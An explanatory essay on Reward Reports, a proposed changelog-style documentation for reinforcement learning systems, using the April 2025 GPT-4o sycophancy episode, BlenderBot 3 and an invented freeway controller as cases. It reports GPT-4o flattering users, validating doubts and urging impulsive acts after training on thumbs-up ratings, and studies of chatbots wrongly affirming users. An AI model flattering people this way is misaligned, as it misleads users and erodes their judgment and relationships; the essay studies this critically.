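By 2023 Gilbert and colleagues were applying the scheme to chatbots. The conversation so far is the state, the reply is the action, and a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down can serve as the reward. Control feedback is the model's choice of words in response to the conversation, and behaviour feedback is retraining on users' reactions. Exogenous feedback includes changes in how people write or search the web. Lambert and Calandra instead call the retraining itself exogenous. The original definition is more useful because it separates the ratings used in retraining, which a developer can count, from the chatbot's effects on users' lives, which a developer mostly can't see.

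Lambert and colleagues warned in their 2023 history that tuning popular models on users' experiences could make desired abilities come and go with each round of training. Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed its standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

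OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with newer data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes that these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

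A calculation with invented numbers shows how a moderate change in a weight can reverse what the model learns. Suppose that a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal and 2 points higher on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.3, the frank answer wins by 0.4 points. If the weight is 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. With β = 0.1, full training would multiply the odds of flattery by about 0.02 at the lower weight and by 7.4 at the higher one.

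OpenAI's tests did not stop the release, because its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the favorable results. This is an example of objective mismatch. Lambert and Calandra's account covers training, but here the mismatch also affected the release tests, because the user approval OpenAI used as a check was much the same thing it had just added to the reward.

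In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) describes the episode as partly ordinary over-optimization. He infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single answers, and that this model was too easy to exploit. He adds that reinforcement learning, given several rewards, will always optimize the simplest one, which is too strong because the weight given to each reward also matters. He also reports a suggestion by Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer. A paid labeler judging answers to someone else's prompts has less reason to favor flattery.

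Lambert reports that many respected people in the field thought OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose, to keep users coming back. He disagrees, and blames an error in training and evaluation. He cites staff who shape model behaviour at the leading laboratories, who have told him they aren't thinking about user retention. That may well be true of them, but a company can produce a flattering model unintentionally if it trains on users' approval and then releases the version that users like.

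### What flattery does to users

People seem to like sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In the preprint of this work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

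They also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half the chatbots endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other half did not. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. If they had been rating answers for ChatGPT, their ratings would have favoured the version that made them less willing to repair the relationship.

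The experiment measured people's intentions right after a chat, not what they later did. It also had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may come from the other chatbot talking people out of their position. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports on people who discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering chatbot over several weeks. The chatbot made them feel good at the time, but they became no more intellectually humble and no more connected to the people around them. They also came to find dealing with other people harder.

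This comes closer to exogenous feedback, since the chatbot had changed something in its users' lives outside the conversation. Neither study tested the rest of the loop, in which those users rate answers differently as a result and a developer trains the next model on their ratings.

### Is every retrained system reinforcement learning?

In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues concede that social media sites mostly used ordinary prediction models, which engineers retrained from time to time. They call this "human-driven RL" and argue that the same risks apply. The label is somewhat useful because it draws attention to what a product is rewarded for over many updates, which nobody would learn by testing one version at a time.

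It also stretches the term so far that, on their definition, a program that sorts photographs does reinforcement learning, with accuracy as its reward and a horizon of one step. More importantly, the label blurs the difference between a system that plans to change people and one that changes them as a side effect. The white paper's own appendix draws this distinction, explaining that contextual bandits, algorithms that choose one action at a time and ignore its later effects on the user, cannot plan to manipulate anyone over a longer period. Lambert and Calandra point out that standard RLHF is a method of this kind. Flattery earned GPT-4o good ratings immediately, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that training rewarded it for making people dependent on it a month later.

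The difference affects the remedy. A short planning horizon protects users from a system that would otherwise learn to manipulate them, but it would not have prevented the GPT-4o update. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could reduce flattery that people later regret. But a model trained directly on satisfaction over months could also score well by changing what satisfies people, which is what Gilbert and colleagues feared from video recommenders with long horizons.

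## What would a Reward Report record, and has anyone adopted it?

After the GPT-4o update failed, OpenAI explained which reward signals it had changed and what its tests had missed. Three years earlier, Gilbert and colleagues had proposed that developers keep this kind of account in a Reward Report, which they would start before release and update for as long as the system runs. The template has six parts.

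| Part | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| System details | Who built and runs the system, when the current reward took effect, and whom to contact |
| Optimization intent | The system's purpose and planning horizon, the measurements in its reward, other measurements that people watch, and known ways the reward can fail |
| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over, whom else it affects, and how they can contest its decisions |
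| Implementation | How the developer constructed the reward, measures its components, collects data and retrains the system |
| Evaluation | The tests before release, how well they predict behaviour in use, and the standards the system must meet |
| System maintenance | The schedule for reviewing the report, events that call for an earlier review, and a changelog |

The second part separates performance metrics, which the developer uses to optimize or tune the system, from oversight metrics, which people only monitor. The reward for a traffic-control system might include average speed, while engineers separately monitor the longest time any driver waits. Training does not directly optimize that waiting time, so monitoring it can reveal a problem that the reward does not capture.

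Update triggers are events that call for an early review. They might include a measurement crossing a safety threshold or a demand for an audit from a group with the right to make one. The changelog gives the date of each change, the reason for it and what the developer has learned since the last entry. Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference between a Reward Report and earlier kinds of documentation.

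Developers already had model cards, which give a trained model's recommended uses and test results, and datasheets, which describe how and why a dataset was collected. Each describes its subject at one point in time. A developer could issue a new model card with every version, but Gilbert and colleagues reply that the cards would still leave out why the developer chose particular learning algorithms, what the developer expected of them, and what evidence would challenge those expectations. That is a fair criticism of what model cards usually contain, though a developer could add this information to them.

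*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) gives a better reason for a separate document. Many products combine several models, and a model card for each one would not explain how they behave together.

### An invented freeway controller

To show how a report would grow, Gilbert and colleagues wrote one for a controller that manages traffic at a freeway exit. The simulator behind it, Project Flow, is real, but they invented the deployment, the meetings and the complaints. In their story, California's transport department, Caltrans, runs the controller at an exit from State Route 24 in the Oakland and Berkeley area. The controller sends driving advice to self-driving cars that subscribe to it, so that they smooth out stop-and-go waves in the traffic around them. Its reward at each moment is

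r = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × (sum over subscribed cars of max(1 − h, 0))

Here v is the speed of the traffic in metres per second, and h is the gap between a car and the one ahead, in seconds. The target speed is 25 metres per second, or about 55 miles per hour. The first term is a fixed bonus for every moment without a collision, since a collision ends the simulation.

If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and ten subscribed cars each follow half a second behind the car ahead, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.5 = 19.5. Speeding up the traffic by half a metre per second would offset the 0.5 penalty for all ten cars driving that close. A city engineer who saw the formula might well question that trade-off, and Gilbert and colleagues want Reward Reports to start discussions of this sort.

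The first changelog entry, from October 2020, describes a controller that has run only in simulation. Caltrans switches it on in January 2021 and agrees to meet the public works departments of Berkeley and Oakland about every six weeks. By February the controller is performing worse on the road than it did in simulation. The engineers decide that 500 metres of simulated freeway was too short for realistic traffic to develop, so they extend the planning horizon to 800 metres.

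In April, Caltrans notices that the controller behaves differently around diesel vehicles. Accidents and drivers' complaints have not increased, so officials only add diesel traffic to the oversight metrics. In May they note that far fewer diesel vehicles are using the exit, and again leave the controller unchanged. In June, residents near Emeryville, the next city to the west, complain about noise and fumes from diesel vehicles on their streets. Officials review the changelog, work out that the controller has been discouraging these vehicles from using the exit, and set up a task force.

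The changelog helps the officials find the cause, but it doesn't prevent the harm. They had a written warning for more than two months and had to decide for themselves whether it was serious enough to act on. The case also isn't evidence that reports work, because Gilbert and colleagues could write it so that somebody had started counting diesel vehicles in time, which a real agency might not have done.

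### A real chatbot

BlenderBot 3 was a chatbot that Meta put online in August 2022 for adults in the United States. It could search the internet and remember earlier conversations, and users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Gilbert and colleagues compiled its Reward Report from Meta's publications, with help from the team that built the chatbot.

The report shows that the chatbot's purpose was unsettled. Gilbert and colleagues list three possible goals: keeping up a conversation, improving from feedback, or a mix of both within safety limits. They note that Meta could change the priorities after release. They list users' thumbs ratings and several safety classifiers under performance metrics, but describe the reward as minimizing safety risk under reward details. The two entries describe different rewards, which suggests that Gilbert and colleagues could not establish what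 Meta would optimize.

They also report that crowdworkers rated 64.8% of the largest model's responses good before release, while users reacted positively to only about 4% afterwards. Both figures come from Meta's paper *BlenderBot 3* (2022), but they are not comparable, because the crowdworkers had to judge the responses, whereas users could ignore the buttons and nearly always did. Gilbert and colleagues warned that users may react only to the best and worst messages, and that Meta could therefore underestimate how often the chatbot was unhelpful or rude.

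Other parts of the report are empty or vague. The fields for how Meta measured the reward and for engineering details with a surprisingly large effect are blank. Meta had not published its retraining schedule, and its criteria for retraining were unclear. Under update triggers, Gilbert and colleagues could only guess that a public scandal might lead to a review. They also left open how Meta would weigh users' feedback against paid labels and how it would keep detecting trolls as the trolls adapted.

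The published report ends in January 2023. That June, Meta researchers Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) partly answered both questions in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They had crowdworkers judge samples of the chatbot's messages from the first few months of deployment. Users had liked 2.26% of the messages in that period, but the crowdworkers rated 83.1% of a sample good. The crowdworkers also found nothing wrong with 45.8% of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate. Training on every complaint as if it were correct would therefore have penalized many acceptable answers.

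Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the crowdworkers' judgments and users' feedback, and looked for ways to filter out hostile input. Evaluators rated 94.4% of the retrained chatbot's responses good, compared with 85.3% for the original. The changelog should record details like these, including what feedback arrived, how far Meta could trust it, and what Meta did with it.

### Questions for developers of reward models

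The template works best for a reward someone wrote down, like the freeway formula. With RLHF, fully explaining how the developer constructed the reward means describing the labelers, their instructions and their disagreements. In the 2023 history, Lambert and colleagues list questions that cover this. Who labeled the data, and how many people does it take to represent a population? Did professional labelers follow the instructions or their own values? Did the developer treat disagreement as noise or as information? Should a preference about healthcare count the same as one about food?

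They also want developers to publish test results and the reward's learning curve, which shows how the reward rose during training. Researchers in other areas of reinforcement learning commonly share these curves, but papers on RLHF often give only a final accuracy. With the full curve, a reader could check whether the reward kept rising after the answers stopped improving.

Lambert and colleagues recommend using Reward Reports to check, over repeated rounds of training, whether a model still matches the instructions its labelers received. They call for both benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Red-teaming a reward model is simpler than red-teaming a chatbot because a reward model outputs a single number. Testers can compare the scores it gives harmful and neutral texts, or search for strings of text that score unexpectedly high, since the policy may find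 them too.

Lambert and colleagues ask developers to release reward models, at least in part, because outsiders can't attack a private reward model the way they can attack a closed chatbot through its public interface. The company may also reuse that reward model to train its next chatbot.

This request has had some success among open developers. Lambert's team at the Allen Institute for AI published a reward model with its Tülu 3 language models in 2024, along with the preference data and training code. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the reward models behind ChatGPT and Claude private, so researchers can't check whether those models overrate flattery, as they can with Tülu 3's.

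### Use in court

In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues match control, behaviour and exogenous feedback with antitrust, liability and administrative law, mostly as they work in the United States.

Their antitrust example is a company whose self-driving cars come to manage traffic across a city. If the company's Reward Report listed the designs it had rejected, a regulator could ask whether one of them would have restricted competitors less. The authorities might also treat the fleet as a common carrier, which must serve everyone on fair terms, as a railway must. Gilbert and colleagues see a natural connection between control feedback and antitrust, but the connection relies partly on two meanings of "control", since a system can respond closely to traffic without giving its owner power over a market.

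Liability is a better match. A negligence claim usually depends on whether the designer could have foreseen the harm, which is hard to show when nobody can explain how a system reached its decisions. Gilbert and colleagues call Reward Reports "design receipts". If a fleet learned to exploit the traffic signals in a residential area, a report's dated entries would help a court decide whether the designers failed to record this, the fleet's managers hid it, or the city approved the fleet despite a warning.

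But a company that knows a court may read its report has a reason to write vaguely. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that comparing alternative designs in advance would help designers avoid negligence. This reassures a company that chose the safest design, but not one that rejected a safer design because it cost more.

Administrative law applies when private software takes over public decisions. Gilbert and colleagues imagine a system that recommends when to close businesses during a pandemic. In their example, the officials don't understand the technical choices behind the system, and the vendor lacks the expertise to judge when to use it. A Reward Report would show which choices came from officials and which from the vendor. In the long run, Gilbert and colleagues want public authorities to certify such systems and their designers to hold credentials, as civil engineers do.

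### Signs of adoption

There are few public signs that anyone outside the project uses the template. The project's own members wrote its published examples, which cover BlenderBot 3, the invented freeway, the film site MovieLens and DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero. Meta's team helped with one, which is the closest a large developer has come to using the template. On the project's website, Gilbert and colleagues invite contributions and advertise for interns to help develop the reports. The site still lists Lambert at Hugging Face, which he left in 2023, so nobody seems to have maintained it for years. A company may be using the template privately.

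Gilbert soon saw limits in the design. With two co-authors, one of whom had worked on the BlenderBot report, he compared AI documentation with the environmental impact statements that US agencies have had to write since 1970. Mehta, Gilbert and their co-author argue that these statements often justified projects rather than holding anyone accountable. They think Canada's questionnaire for government algorithms, which includes yes-or-no questions such as whether the stakes are very high, may likewise work mainly as a "bureaucratic rubber stamp".

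Mehta and colleagues admire one feature of impact statements, the requirement that agencies answer every public comment. This became a heavy burden, and one project in 2020 drew about 59,000 comments. Mehta and colleagues concede that Reward Reports cannot track a system's performance on key measures over time. They propose collecting users' comments continuously and sorting them by standard metrics, such as the seven in Stanford's HELM benchmark, which include accuracy, bias and toxicity. That would make the comments manageable, but it could hide new problems. None of the seven metrics measures flattery, so complaints about GPT-4o's flattery would have had no obvious category.

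### What developers disclose now

Leading developers now publish much of what a Reward Report would contain, across several documents. OpenAI and Anthropic release system cards for their major models. These cards mainly report capability and safety tests from around the time of release. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave, which partly overlaps with the optimization intent section of a Reward Report.

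The Model Spec, however, describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, not what training rewards. It already included an instruction not to be sycophantic in February 2025, two months before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Readers could tell from the Spec that the flattery was a mistake, but not that OpenAI had added users' ratings to the reward.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies on what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, though the researchers also changed the criteria. Companies disclosed especially little about their training data and how people use the models after release, the information a changelog needs.

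The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a Reward Report. Since August 2025 it has required most developers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date documentation of their main design choices, the reasons for them, and what the model is "designed to optimise for". The EU did not get this idea from Reward Reports, since the Act's first draft, from April 2021, already used nearly the same words for high-risk systems. Gilbert and colleagues cite that draft among frameworks that often assume a system stays the same. This was partly unfair, because the draft also required a description of any changes over a system's lifetime.

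The EU's rules also deal with trade secrecy in a way the template does not. Developers of general-purpose models must show this documentation to regulators who request it, and a reduced version to companies that build on the model, but they don't have to publish it. This protects commercial secrets but excludes the residents, users and civil society groups that Gilbert and colleagues wanted to involve.

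### Cost, secrecy and self-reporting

How useful a public report can be depends largely on how much a system's operators disclose. The MovieLens report is much more complete than the BlenderBot report because the researchers who run MovieLens have published how it works. The report gives the exact reward for ranking films, 90% predicted rating and 10% recent popularity, and notes that popularity had no weight before version 4. It also notes that the site records when users rate a film, not when they watch it, which makes the effect of a recommendation hard to detect. Companies have little commercial reason to be this open about a chatbot, and Lambert and colleagues propose partial release as a compromise but don't say which parts matter most.

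The more often a system changes, the more work it takes to keep its Reward Report current. In a short workshop version of their paper, Gilbert and colleagues use Facebook's news feed to show why records are necessary. Facebook balanced hundreds of parameters, updated them several times a day, and could no longer trace harmful effects to particular changes. But nobody can write a thoughtful entry several times a day. Regular reviews, as in the freeway example, would keep the work manageable, though a reviewer would still need an automatic log to find which change caused a harmful effect.

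Self-reporting is the hardest problem, because even honest developers make mistakes. In the freeway report, Gilbert and colleagues describe an hour-long simulation with steps of 0.2 seconds, but give the total as 1,800 steps. An hour would take 18,000, so a reader can't tell whether the controller trained on an hour of traffic at a time or on six minutes. To address this, they propose having third parties audit reports and letting academics and civil society groups contribute to them.

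Auditors can correct errors like this one, but they would also need to look for problems the developer never tested for. A Reward Report for GPT-4o could have listed the new signal from users' ratings, and an outsider might have predicted that it would lead the model to flatter users. But the evaluation section would have contained mostly good results, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.
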